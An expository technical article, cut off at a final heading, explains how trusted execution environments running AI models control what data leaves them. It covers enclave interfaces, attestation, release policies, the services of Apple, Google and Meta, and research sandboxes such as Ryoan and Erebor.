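# Controlling What Leaves a Trusted Execution Environment in an AI System

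## What a trusted execution environment is and how data leaves it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor and its memory that hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Companies use TEEs to run AI models on other people's computers because the administrators of those computers then cannot read the model or the data it processes. However, the results must leave the TEE to be useful, and ordinary software has to carry them from there. A release is any movement of information out of the TEE, whether intended or not.

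Suppose a company has trained a classifier to read a hospital's chest X-rays. The classifier is a neural network that takes an X-ray and a few lines of the patient's record and returns a finding and a score, such as "pneumonia, 0.93". The company runs it on a server rented from a cloud provider, in an enclave, meaning one isolated program or virtual machine inside a TEE. The provider's staff can inspect anything in the server's ordinary memory, but not the network's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the X-ray while the enclave works on it. What does the server's operator learn from the answer when it leaves the enclave?

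What the operator learns depends on the software, since the isolation is the same in every case. If the enclave writes the finding into ordinary memory as plain text, the operator learns the diagnosis. If the enclave first encrypts the finding with a key that it shares only with the hospital, the operator still learns when the reply went out, how long it was and how long the work took. If replies about sick patients are longer than replies about healthy ones, the operator can infer the diagnosis from the length alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from a security company and an AI developer, describes both arrangements. In some services the provider decrypts the customer's data before handing it to the enclave, so the provider can read both the question and the answer, while in others only the enclave can decrypt the data.

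### The isolated area and the ordinary system

The usual definitions come from GlobalPlatform, an industry association that writes specifications for secure devices. Its *TEE System Architecture* (2018) defines a TEE as an execution environment that runs alongside a rich execution environment (REE) but is isolated from it. The REE is the ordinary operating system and everything that runs on it or supports it. It is called "rich" because it offers far more features than the small system inside the TEE. To the TEE, everything in the REE is untrusted. Security engineers call the ordinary software and its operator together the host, and they design systems assuming that the host may be hostile.

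The European standards body ETSI adopted both definitions in *The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022). It added that no single definition is generally accepted, because each processor vendor has its own design, mostly incompatible with the others. It instead listed eight security functions: memory isolation, confidentiality of code and of data, integrity of code and of data, remote attestation, a check that the processor is genuine, and sealed storage. None of the eight limits what the software inside may send out. GlobalPlatform's text mentions data leaving only as an exception to its guarantee of confidentiality, which holds "unless explicitly shared with entities outside the TEE".

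GlobalPlatform allows a TEE to use some of the REE's resources without permission, but forbids the REE to access the TEE's resources unless it has specific permission. Code inside the TEE can therefore access parts of the host even when the host has no access to the TEE.

Hardware makers have built this separation in three main forms. The common one on phones is Arm's TrustZone, which gives the processor an additional "secure state". The processor can reach secure memory and secure peripherals only while it is in that state, according to Arm's *GlobalPlatform based Trusted Execution Environment and TrustZone*. A small operating system runs there and hosts trusted applications, which ordinary apps call on for sensitive work. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Architecture* gives the example of a banking app whose authentication code can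 sit inside the TEE while other parts of the app stay outside. These environments can have very little memory, since GlobalPlatform's minimum for a compliant TEE is 5 kilobytes of working heap for a trusted application, though most products offer far more.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) put the boundary inside a single program. The processor sets aside a range of the program's memory as the enclave, and, by Intel's definition, only code in that range can access the data there. The rest of the program and the operating system stay outside. A developer therefore has to split an application in two and decide which functions go in the enclave.

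The third form is the confidential virtual machine, in which hardware such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP isolates an entire virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines on a server. The developer doesn't have to split the application, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the boundary then contains a whole operating system and its services, any of which an attacker may try to exploit.

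Large neural networks also need a GPU or another accelerator, which is separate from the main processor. In 2022 ETSI knew of no TEE for specialised AI hardware, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic cited NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. A confidential virtual machine can decrypt the hospital's X-ray and encrypt it again for the GPU, so that the host handles only ciphertext in transit. Alternatively, only the GPU holds the key, and the main processor passes along data it cannot read. If the accelerator lacks these features, engineers can still attach it to the enclave by restricting which software may address it. The data then travels unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this approach as "not airtight".

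### One request, from call to exit

The crossing is easiest to follow in SGX, where every entry and exit is an explicit function call. After the encrypted X-ray arrives at the server, the part of the application outside the enclave requests a finding.

1. The outside code calls one of the functions that the enclave offers. A processor instruction named EENTER, which Intel's processor manual documents, transfers control to the code in protected memory. The host chooses which function to call, in what order and with what arguments.
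2. A wrapper function copies the arguments in. Intel's development kit generates such wrappers from a declaration in which the developer marks each memory buffer "in", "out" or both and states its size. According to Intel (2016), the wrapper checks that the buffer does not straddle the enclave's boundary, and the real function then works on the copy. For the answer, the wrapper sets aside an empty buffer inside the enclave and fills it with zeros.
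3. The enclave decrypts the X-ray and runs the classifier. A memory encryption engine encrypts whatever the processor stores in memory and decrypts it only for the computation, as described in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*.
4. When the function finishes, the wrapper copies the answer buffer to the address outside that the caller supplied. From this moment the host can read it.
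5. The instruction EEXIT returns control to the caller, along with a status code for the call and whatever value the function itself returned.

Data leaves the enclave at step 4 and, to a small extent, at step 5. The wrapper checks addresses and sizes but not what the buffer holds, so an encrypted finding, an unencrypted one and a page of the patient's record all pass if the length fits the declaration. Developers can also turn off the copying for speed by marking a buffer "user_check". The wrapper then passes only the buffer's address, and the enclave reads and writes the host's memory directly, with no checks except the developer's own.

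TrustZone systems work similarly but use different terms. OP-TEE's *GlobalPlatform API*, the documentation of a widely available open-source TEE, describes how an ordinary app opens a session with a trusted application, invokes one or more commands and closes the session. The two sides exchange data through shared memory, and each buffer is tagged as input or output. Comments in Debian's *tee_client_api.h* note that the TEE may also update a buffer's size field to show how much room the output needs, which gives the host further information. AMD's *TEE/Global Platform* (2024) describes the same pattern for AI hardware, where an ordinary application uses a secured AI accelerator by sending its request to a trusted application, which drives the device on its behalf.

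### The other ways out

The return value is the most visible way data leaves an enclave, but calls to outside functions also expose data. An SGX enclave cannot use the operating system directly, because the processor does not allow input and output instructions inside it. The enclave has to call a function outside to write a file, send a network packet or coordinate two threads. The host sees the arguments of each call and when the enclave made it. Intel's developer guide for SGX warns that an attacker who watches the sequence of calls may learn something about the secrets behind it. If the classifier fetched an extra file only for suspected tumours, the operator could tell from the call alone that it suspected one.

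When code in the enclave calls an outside function, the developer's buffer markings have the opposite effect from a call into the enclave. A buffer marked "in" goes into the outside function, so its data leaves the enclave. The host may also falsely report what it did with the data, for example by reporting that it saved a file that it dropped.

Data can also leave through logs and error messages. GlobalPlatform provides one service that passes debugging messages from a trusted application to ordinary apps or to equipment off the device, and another that reports how a trusted application ended when it failed. A log line such as "image 4417: low contrast, left lung" would help the company's engineers, but it would also reveal something about a patient to the operator.

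An enclave loses its memory when it closes, so it must encrypt anything it needs later and store it on the host's disk. The host can still see how large the stored data is and when it changes. It can also delete the data or replace it with an older copy, which is called rollback. GlobalPlatform asks for a minimum level of protection against rollback but accepts that the physical storage may be in the REE. Data sent to an accelerator also passes through the host, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list memory dumps and performance counters on the accelerator as ways to bypass the boundary.

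A side channel leaks information through a by-product of the enclave's work, such as its timing, the size of its messages or its pattern of memory accesses, without the enclave executing any instruction to send that information. For example, the enclave shares the processor's caches with other software, so another program can time its own memory accesses to infer which locations the enclave has used.

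### Attestation, sealing and the trusted computing base

Before the hospital sends an X-ray, it needs to know that the enclave is running the classifier and not a program that copies X-rays. Remote attestation provides a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code an enclave is running. While the host loads an SGX enclave, the processor computes a 256-bit hash, called the measurement, of the code, the initial data and their positions in memory. Changing any of these changes the measurement.

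In the exchange that Intel's guide describes, the hospital's computer first sends a random number, so that nobody can replay an old statement. The enclave obtains a report from the hardware that binds its measurement to the random number and a fresh public key. Another enclave, supplied by Intel, checks the report and signs it with a key specific to the device. The hospital verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. It also checks that the enclave is not in debug mode, which leaves the memory open to inspection. Only if these checks pass, it encrypts a secret key with the enclave's public key and sends it. The hospital and the enclave can then communicate through the host without the host being able to read their messages.

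Attestation identifies the code running in a TEE but does not show whether that code is safe. A classifier that wrote every X-ray to the host's disk in plain text would pass attestation just as a careful one would. ETSI notes that running a program in a TEE does not fix the program's flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code and rebuild the program to confirm that the audited source matches what runs.

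Sealing encrypts data so that it can be stored outside an enclave and read again only by the same enclave. The processor derives the key, and the developer chooses what counts as the same enclave. If the key is tied to the enclave's measurement, only identical code on the same machine can decrypt the data. If the key is tied to the author's signature, any version of the product that the author has signed at the same or a higher security level can decrypt it. This makes updates simple, but a later version with looser rules about what may leave the enclave can also decrypt everything that an earlier, stricter version sealed.

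The protection depends on the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for it to hold. For the hospital, the base includes the processor, the classifier's code, the libraries that code uses, the support software that Intel's kit adds, and the GPU and its firmware if there is one. It excludes the host's operating system, which is the main benefit. Intel advises developers to keep the enclave small because a bug in any one component can compromise the whole. The manufacturer is also part of the base. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes in *Trusted execution environments* that users must trust the maker's system of signing keys as well as its hardware.

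### Why isolation does not settle release

The problem of controlling what an isolated program gives away is much older than TEEs. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else wrote. A well-built system can stop the program from reading anything the customer has not given it, but the program may still pass the data it was given to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

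Lampson gave several examples of how the program could leak data. It could keep the data in its own memory until its owner next calls it, or write the data to a file. It could also encode the data in the bill for its services, or vary its disk use so that another program could read a message from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson grouped these paths into storage, "legitimate channels" such as the bill, and "covert channels", which nobody intended for communication at all. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes the legitimate channels as declared outputs.

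The hospital's score is a declared output. Computers commonly store such a number in 64 bits, so a dishonest or faulty program could put another patient's data, or a few of the network's weights, into the digits after "0.93" without anyone noticing. If the enclave rounds the score to two decimals, the score can take only 101 values and carries less than 7 bits. Lampson similarly said of the bill that a fixed form reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it is much harder. Even with rounding, a thousand answers can carry more than 6,600 bits.

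Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program, but he judged it "quite impractical". His workable version let the program call others if each was either confined too or trusted, and the operating system was the trusted party that policed the channels. A TEE cannot rely on this version because the operating system is part of the host, from which the customer wants protection, and it handles every file or packet that leaves the enclave. Whatever enforces limits on release must therefore be inside the trusted computing base.

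Every working system needs declassification, which is a deliberate, authorised exception to the rule that nothing derived from a secret may leave. Without an exception, the rule would block even the finding, which is derived from the X-ray. The release policy defines which data may leave, in what form, to whom and how often. For the hospital, it might allow one finding from a fixed list and a score to two decimals, encrypted for the hospital, once per X-ray. The processor does not provide or enforce this policy, so a person has to write it, and a person or a piece of software has to apply it.

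Encryption controls who can read an answer, but an authorised reader can still learn too much from it. According to the ICO, a TEE provides input privacy because it protects data during the computation. It provides output privacy, which limits what the results reveal, only if the code inside performs some computation for that purpose.

How much is too much depends on whose secret is at stake. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties:

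| Party | In the example | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The company that trained the classifier | To keep the weights and the network's design from the operator and the customer |
| Data owner | The hospital | To keep X-rays and findings from the operator and the company |
| Operator (service provider) | The cloud provider | To host the service while assuring the others that it cannot read their secrets |

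The hospital, the company and the operator each treat the other two as possible attackers. Encrypting the finding hides it from the operator, as the hospital wants, but does not stop the hospital from sending thousands of images and using the replies to reconstruct the company's classifier. The patients whose records were used as training data also have an interest, although they take no part in the transaction, because the model's answers may reveal that their records were included.

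Engineers and researchers hold four differing views on how to control release. The first is that the attested program should decide what leaves, because outsiders can check its code before they entrust it with anything. The second is that a separate mechanism should restrict what the program releases, because programs of realistic size contain mistakes that audits miss. The third is that the enclave may send intermediate results, the values a network computes on the way to its answer, to faster hardware outside if it first masks them with secret random numbers. The fourth is that the system must limit how detailed its answers are or how many times anyone may ask, because even a correct answer to the right recipient reveals information about the model and the data behind it.

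## The view that the attested program should decide what leaves

Apple, Google and Meta each run a cloud AI service in which the attested software inside the TEE determines what leaves it. The companies try to keep that software small, let outsiders inspect at least part of it, and use remote attestation to show which version is running.

The main argument for this design is that only the program's code distinguishes the finding from the patient's record or the network's weights, since the processor handles them all as bytes in memory. A rule such as "send one finding and a score to two decimals" is therefore easiest to write in the program itself, where a reviewer can also find it. A separate checker would need additional code to make the same distinctions, and that code would also have to work correctly.

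The design also lets customers check the rule before they send anything. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 description of its service, contrasts this with ordinary cloud AI. An ordinary provider may promise not to log user data, but a software update can add routine logging that accidentally captures some of it, and outside researchers have no way to notice. With attestation, the hospital's computer can refuse to send an X-ray unless the server proves that it runs an approved version of the software.

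### Controls at the boundary

Reviewers know where to look when a program has a fixed list of entry points. In SGX, the developer declares every function the host may call and every outside function the enclave may call, so the list covers all deliberate crossings of the enclave boundary. Confidential virtual machines have no such declaration, but their builders can get a similar effect by removing the network. Meta's security guide *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes a virtual machine without network interfaces. Traffic enters and leaves through a few controlled paths over VSOCK, a channel between a virtual machine and its host.

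Declaring each buffer's size and direction limits how much data a mistake can release. Suppose the classifier's declaration allows one "out" buffer of 32 bytes. A faulty program could fill it with the wrong data, but it would need 31,250 calls to send out a one-megabyte X-ray.

The enclave protects its checks by copying each request into private memory, then checking and using only that copy. If it worked from a buffer shared with the host, the host could change the request after the enclave checked it but before the enclave used it. This is called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. For example, the host could request a 32-byte answer, wait for the check to pass, and then change the length to 4,096 bytes. The enclave would then send the answer along with the next 4,064 bytes of its memory.

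Other designs get the same protection without a copy. Huang, Kao and colleagues explain in *EXIA* that Penglai, a TEE for RISC-V processors, uses a trusted monitor to allow each shared page only one owner at a time, so the host loses access while the enclave uses the page. For accelerators without their own TEE, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest one-way memory, where the accelerator writes its outputs to a range that only the enclave can read.

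If the program encrypts the answer with a key that only the recipient and the enclave hold, the host can pass the answer on but can't read it. A reviewer worried about the operator then has to check which key the program uses, and can worry less about the path the answer takes. Without padding, the length of the message remains visible. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues found in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), an audit by the security firm NCC Group, that Google's service adds no padding, so an observer can work out the length of each request and response. They considered this leak hard to exploit by itself but recommended that especially sensitive applications consider padding.

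Attested key release makes the other controls binding. The company's weights are stored encrypted on the host's disk, and a key management service releases the decryption key only to an enclave whose measurement is on an approved list. If somebody changes the program so that it logs more, the measurement changes and the weights stay encrypted. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to confidential AI deployments, the key-release policy links the parties' other agreements, including the permitted network paths and the logging rules.

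### The confidential inference reference design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic combine most of these controls in a reference design with three components: a service that runs the model, a procedure for encrypting the model beforehand, and an environment for building the enclave program.

The enclave program is a generic loader. It contains neither weights nor any description of the network, because anyone who obtained the program could extract them. It fetches the encrypted model and the key, decrypts the model and runs it on the customer's input. Since the program contains no secrets, its owners can publish it. The same program can also serve many models and may seldom need to change, so reviewers do not have to review it again for each new model.

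On the host, the service provider runs the software that starts the enclave, as well as the proxies that carry the enclave's messages. The enclave can communicate only through one predefined tunnel to these programs. The tunnel carries the encrypted weights, the exchange with the key service, and the customer's questions and answers.

The enclave obtains the model's key through the same kind of attested exchange that the hospital uses to share its own key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss three places where the key service could run:

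- The cloud provider can host it, which is the most convenient option. However, an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights outside any enclave.
- The model owner can run it on a machine of its own. The owner then has to secure that machine and verify attestation documents correctly, which is difficult engineering.
- It can run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves. Some current enclaves make this hard because they lack persistent storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require it anyway.

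The design's one broad rule for outputs is that the program must do nothing with the weights or the customer's data beyond what inference strictly requires. In particular, it must not send decrypted weights through the tunnel. The model owner must be able to audit the path that the weights take. The design can also let the customer audit the path of its own data, so that the hospital can confirm that the program does not save, copy or log X-rays in a way that allows later access. If this option is left out, the hospital has to trust the model owner.

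The paper does not specify a format or filter for the enclave's own logs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do recommend logging every use of the key service so that investigators can trace illicit decryption. For high-risk models, they also suggest keeping the service offline except when an enclave needs the key.

The threat model assumes that the attacker controls every machine, network and storage system around the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate flaws in purchased components, such as the processor, from flaws that the builders of the service introduce. Several of the builders' flaws lead directly to an unintended release. A bug in the code that reads inputs may let an attacker run code inside the enclave or read its memory, and an outdated list of permitted outside services may leave a path open that the program no longer needs. If a retired version of the enclave has a known flaw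 and can still obtain the key, an attacker can start that version, let it pass attestation and then exploit the flaw. The model owner therefore has to withdraw key access whenever it retires a version.

### What three deployed services let out

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the user's device. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones, and Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests wording. All three encrypt requests so that only attested servers can read them. They are also designed to discard the user's data after the request or session and to prevent administrators from accessing it. They differ in what operational data engineers receive and how much outsiders can inspect.

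| Service | Operational data that may leave | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited | All production software images and some source code |
| Private AI Compute | Nothing by default, with exceptions for each kind of data | Hashes of the server programs and a summary of an outside audit |
| Private Processing | Log lines that match approved patterns, numeric counters and rate-limited diagnostics | The programs, for eligible researchers, but not the models or system prompts |

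Apple's servers have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, so an engineer cannot print a variable and read it later. The data volume's encryption key changes at random with every restart, and the server does not keep the old one, so data written before a restart cannot be read afterward. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose software appears in a public log that Apple cannot alter without being noticed.

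In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. The extension, described in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, keeps the original requirements and adds a separate confidential virtual machine for the attested keys. External inputs do not reach that machine, so a flaw in the code that reads requests would not directly expose the keys. Apple also includes the host's software in the trusted computing base and opens it to the same public inspection, instead of relying on the TEE alone to keep the host out. When it announced the extension, Apple said the Google Cloud version would gain the full set of protections gradually over the summer.

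Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a release policy for each kind of data, based on its sensitivity. These policies cover monitoring, logs and core dumps (copies of a program's memory saved after a crash). For usage statistics, Google receives only anonymous aggregates, for example with differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's data hardly changes the probability of any result.

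Anderson and colleagues examined some of these exits during an audit that took 100 person-days. Google showed them over a shared screen that three key programs produced no core dump when they crashed. But the crash investigation tool still displayed each program's error messages, which could contain user data. Google replied that its software tags all processing of user data and removes everything from the tagged log messages except text fixed in the source code. The auditors had to rely on Google's assurance that private data never reaches the error messages, and they could not confirm that user data stays within the three programs.

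Meta publishes the most detail about its logs. Engineers write a list of message patterns that contain no user data, and a filter inside the virtual machine drops any line that doesn't match one of them. The filter is part of the measured image, so loosening it changes the attestation. During start-up, logs leave unfiltered until the machine has created its encryption keys and tied them to its attestation report. A user's device checks that report before sending any messages, and the machine cannot return to the start-up phase.

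Meta lets numeric counters leave its TEE unfiltered because it considers them free of user data. A counter can still reveal something about a message if its value depends on the message's content and few other requests are in progress. Meta relies on a review of each exported counter to prevent this. It reports processor and memory use only for the whole machine and at a time resolution it considers safe.

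Private Processing also lets some readable text leave the TEE. When a question needs current information, the model in the TEE writes a web search query, which goes unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, so up to 500 characters based on a private conversation can leave per prompt. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries. Users can read the queries afterwards or turn web search off.

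Outside firms have also reviewed this service. NCC Group (2025) included logging and metrics in its review. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones unfixed.

### Showing that a result came from the enclave

Ordinary software outside the TEE also needs a way to verify that a result came from the enclave. The host that delivers "pneumonia, 0.93" to the hospital's record system could have forged it. If the message arrives over an authenticated session with the enclave, the record system can detect a forgery because the host does not have the session key. An auditor who sees the finding a year later needs a signed result, because they took no part in that session.

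The enclave can sign the finding with a private key whose matching public key appears in its attestation report, so anyone who trusts the report can check the signature. Alternatively, the program can put hashes of the input and output into the report, which the hardware signs. Several research systems for machine learning do this, according to *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026).

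Such a signature proves that the result came from an enclave that started with approved code, but not which part of that code produced it, because attestation records the state at launch. Suppose the company keeps a large and a small classifier in the same virtual machine. An attacker who exploits a bug after launch could make the small one produce the result, and the attestation report would look the same.

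To close this gap, Chantasantitam and colleagues built EVOLVE, a system that records which operation wrote an output. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a compiler tool rewrites the program so that its memory writes, apart from those to local variables, pass through a monitor. Calls to functions whose address the program works out while running pass through it too.
2. The monitor sits in the virtual machine's firmware, so the launch measurement covers it. Each model has its own section of memory.
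3. When a user requests a model, the monitor stores the input and allows only that model to write to the output area.
4. During the run, the monitor blocks any other write to the output and any attempt to alter the input or its own records. It also notes each violation.
5. At the end, it places the input, the output and four flags in a report for the hardware to authenticate. The flags show whether the operation started, whether it finished, and whether it made any forbidden writes or calls. The user accepts the result only if all four have the value 1.

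The researchers built a prototype on Intel TDX and formally verified the functions that perform the monitor's checks, though not the whole monitor. They tested it with decision trees and small neural networks, the largest of which was 29 megabytes. Requests took on average 1.07 times as long for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the networks. The monitor cannot detect writes that happen on a GPU, so the method does not yet work for the large models that Apple, Google and Meta serve.

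Huang and colleagues check the inputs instead. Attacks that corrupt an enclave's memory usually begin with data that the user never sent. Their system, EXIA, uses a component inside the TEE that is more privileged than the application. This component hashes everything that enters the application and returns the combined hash with the response. The hospital computes the hash it expects from its own request and rejects the response if the two differ. This works only if the hospital knows every input, which it would not if the server mixed its requests with those of other customers.

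Both systems help the recipient decide whether to trust a result, but neither restricts what the result contains. If the approved classifier writes part of another patient's record into the output area, EVOLVE still sets all four flags to 1.

### How much a review can establish

The approach assumes that reviewers can tell from the code what the program will release. This is realistic for the X-ray classifier, because a reviewer can find the list of permitted findings and the line that rounds the score, and calculate the most information that one answer could carry. But the reviewer cannot tell from the code what the hospital might deduce from thousands of correct answers.

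The deployed services are much larger. Meta's virtual machine includes a Linux kernel and vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in the kernel or in a library such as PyTorch endangers everything in the enclave. Anderson and colleagues had Google's help but still found the code for its encrypted connections complex and hard to navigate, partly because it mixes several programming languages.

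Language models make it harder to check what leaves, however good the code is. A reviewer can confirm that Meta's program cuts search queries to 100 characters, but whether a query mentions a user's illness depends on the model and its instructions. Meta keeps both private, although its public log can show that they have changed.

Reviews may also come too late. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, but a device will trust a listed version whether or not anyone has examined it. A harmful change would leave permanent evidence, but it could release data before a researcher noticed. By November 2025, Google had published only hashes of its server programs, and outside inspection of attestation was still to come. Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google's system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation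 could still authorise a modified server that copies users' data elsewhere.

NVIDIA is less insistent on source review. It says the parties can usually agree on measured builds and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code, although sensitive deployments may need more. Yet it also says confidential computing does not prevent a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable code inside the virtual machine or an application that logs its users' data. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes payments to researchers who find accidental disclosures of this kind, so Apple evidently does not assume that its own reviews catch them all.

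## The view that a separate mechanism should police the program

Critics of letting the attested program decide what to release argue that the program may have flaws and that its author may be untrustworthy. *KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026) argues that enclave software and the hardware under it are too complex to be free of bugs, so a design that assumes a flawless enclave fails as soon as somebody finds a flaw. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) also treats the author as untrusted, because the company that wrote the program may want the data for itself and may be working with the cloud provider. Attestation then proves to the hospital only that the server runs the company's classifier, which the hospital doesn't trust.

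Language models make the problem worse because they run on a large, fast-changing stack of drivers, GPU libraries and communication software. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) calls it "all but impossible" for data owners to establish trust in such code.

Researchers have built two kinds of separate check. A sandbox restricts the program to one output channel, whatever the program computes. Taint tracking marks the secret data and everything computed from it, and stops marked data at the boundary.

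### Confining a program that the data owner does not trust

Ryoan runs a sandbox and a module together in each SGX enclave. The company supplies the module, which processes the data. The sandbox is the same for all users, and they verify it by attestation. The sandbox then checks that the module carries the expected signature. The hospital therefore has to trust the sandbox but does not have to read the company's code.

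The sandbox builds on Native Client, a Google tool for running untrusted machine code. Before the module starts, a validator disassembles it and rejects any code that could reach memory outside the module's own range, bypass the sandbox to call the operating system, or generate new code while running. An X-ray then passes through the enclave as follows:

1. The module starts and loads what it needs, such as its weights. It may use files and the network because it has not yet seen any patient data.
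2. The module reports that it is ready. The sandbox reads in the whole X-ray before handing it over. From this point the module can make no system calls, which are requests to the operating system. The sandbox instead gives it memory from a reserve and temporary files that exist only inside the enclave.
3. The module writes its finding to a buffer. The sandbox pads or cuts the finding to a length that depends only on the size of the input, encrypts it and sends it to the hospital.
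4. The sandbox restores the module's memory to its state before the X-ray arrived.

Step 3 prevents the operator from telling sick patients from healthy ones by the length of the reply. Step 4 prevents one of the leaks that Lampson described, in which a program keeps a customer's data in memory until its owner next calls it. It also prevents the module from hiding one patient's data in the answer about another. Restoring the memory is much faster than restarting the module. In the tests, a virus scanner took about 24 seconds to load its database and 0.12 seconds to process an email, while a reset took less than 10 milliseconds.

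Ryoan can also connect modules from several companies, such as when the classifier's company sends part of the work to another firm. Each piece of data carries tags that name the parties whose secrets it may contain. A module that reads the data takes on its tags, and so does everything the module then writes. A module can remove only its own owner's tag. The sandbox removes the hospital's tag only when it sends the result to the hospital over an authenticated connection, so neither company can send the X-ray elsewhere. Hunt and colleagues compare the tags to taint tracking applied to whole enclaves.

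The module still decides when it finishes, and the operator can see how long it took. If the module can choose among eight durations, it can pass three bits to the operator with each request, or 3,000 bits over a thousand X-rays. A fixed processing time would close this channel, but the prototype does not support one. A malicious module with access to random numbers could leak a different bit each time the hospital resubmitted the same image, and eventually reveal the whole image. Hunt and colleagues also do not cover leaks through caches and other shared hardware.

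Ryoan does not protect a company from its own code. If a bug in the classifier copied some of the weights into the finding, the sandbox would pad, encrypt and deliver them to the hospital.

The sandbox slowed four test applications by between 27% (image recognition) and 419% (a health classifier). The classifier spent only about a millisecond on each record, so the fixed overhead of confinement took up most of its running time. These figures are partly estimates, because the test laptop lacked some SGX instructions that Ryoan needs and the researchers substituted delays for them.

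### A sandbox for confidential virtual machines

The service provider also controls the operating system inside a confidential virtual machine. An enclave nested in the machine could keep that operating system out, but it would not stop the provider's program from sending data out. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) therefore gives an example of a language-model service that combines an enclave and a sandbox inside one such machine to keep users' prompts from leaking.

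*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) provides both protections with a small monitor. It modifies the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that the kernel has to call the monitor to perform sensitive operations such as changing the memory map. At start-up, the hardware measures only the firmware and the monitor. The monitor then scans the kernel and loads it only if no sensitive instructions remain. The monitor has fewer than 5,000 lines of code, so a client has far less software to check than a complete operating system.

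Each client's data goes into its own sandbox. After that, the monitor kills the program if it makes a system call or tries to contact the hypervisor, except to use the monitor's own data channel. The monitor handles requests for information about the processor's features from a stored copy. When a hardware interrupt stops the program, the monitor hides the register contents from the operating system. It pads the results to a fixed length, encrypts them for the client, and overwrites the sandbox's memory with zeros when the session ends.

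Several sandboxes can share read-only memory, which saves space when many clients use the same large model. In one test, eight sandboxes with separate copies of a 4-gigabyte model would have needed about 36 gigabytes, and sharing reduced this to about 8.

Zhang and colleagues tested Erebor with five applications on an Intel server with TDX. The slowdown averaged 8.1% compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The largest slowdown was 13.15%, for a Llama 2 language model with 7 billion parameters. Adapting the program that ran the model took only tens of lines of code. Erebor slows programs less than Ryoan partly because it does not have to restrict a program's individual machine instructions, although the two teams used different hardware and workloads.

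Erebor's prototype simulates the encrypted connection to the client with a debugging file system and omits a check on function returns that Linux did not yet support in the kernel. Erebor also excludes timing and cache channels and does not cover GPUs, on which most large models run.

For large jobs, Lee and colleagues move the sandbox's enforcement out of the computer. A programmable network device, physically separate from the processors that run the untrusted software, handles all network traffic and transmits only encrypted traffic in a regular pattern, so a program cannot signal through the size or timing of its packets. The separation also avoids the side channels that arise when a sandbox shares hardware with the program it confines. Lee and colleagues ran language-model fine-tuning and batch inference on the system and report marginal overhead.

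### Splitting a model between two enclaves

On a phone, an app may have to send private data to someone else's model. In *Protect Data Confidentiality for On-device Machine Learning through Split Inference*, Wang and Habib protect that data by placing the model's first layer in one enclave and its last layer in another. They leave the layers between in ordinary memory.

The app encrypts an image for the input enclave, which decrypts it and applies the first layer. The result leaves the enclave unencrypted, and the untrusted middle layers process it. The output enclave then applies the last layer and encrypts the answer for the app, so the middle layers never handle the original image or the final answer. A third enclave attests the other two for the app and helps the app agree on a separate key with each.

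The middle layers receive values computed from the image, so the protection depends on how hard it is to recover the image from those values. Wang and Habib write the first layer as *O* = φ(*I* ∘ *k* + *b*), where *I* is the image, *k* and *b* are the layer's weights, ∘ is the convolution that combines the image with *k*, and φ is a simple function applied to each result. The attacker sees *O* and would need *k* and *b* to recover *I* accurately.

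This argument is weak if the model's supplier is the attacker, because the supplier normally knows *k* and *b*. Other researchers have published attacks that reconstruct inputs from such values. Wang and Habib reply that existing defences would be compatible with their design, but they tested no attacks or defences. They also assume that the attacker observes the computation but does not alter it.

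They measured the slowdown with MobileNet V1, a small image classifier, on an emulated RISC-V processor. Inference took 71% longer for the largest of three versions and 430% longer for the smallest. Encrypting the image and sending it to the input enclave took about 22 seconds for every version, while the inference itself took only about 5 seconds on the smallest.

### Tracking secrets in hardware

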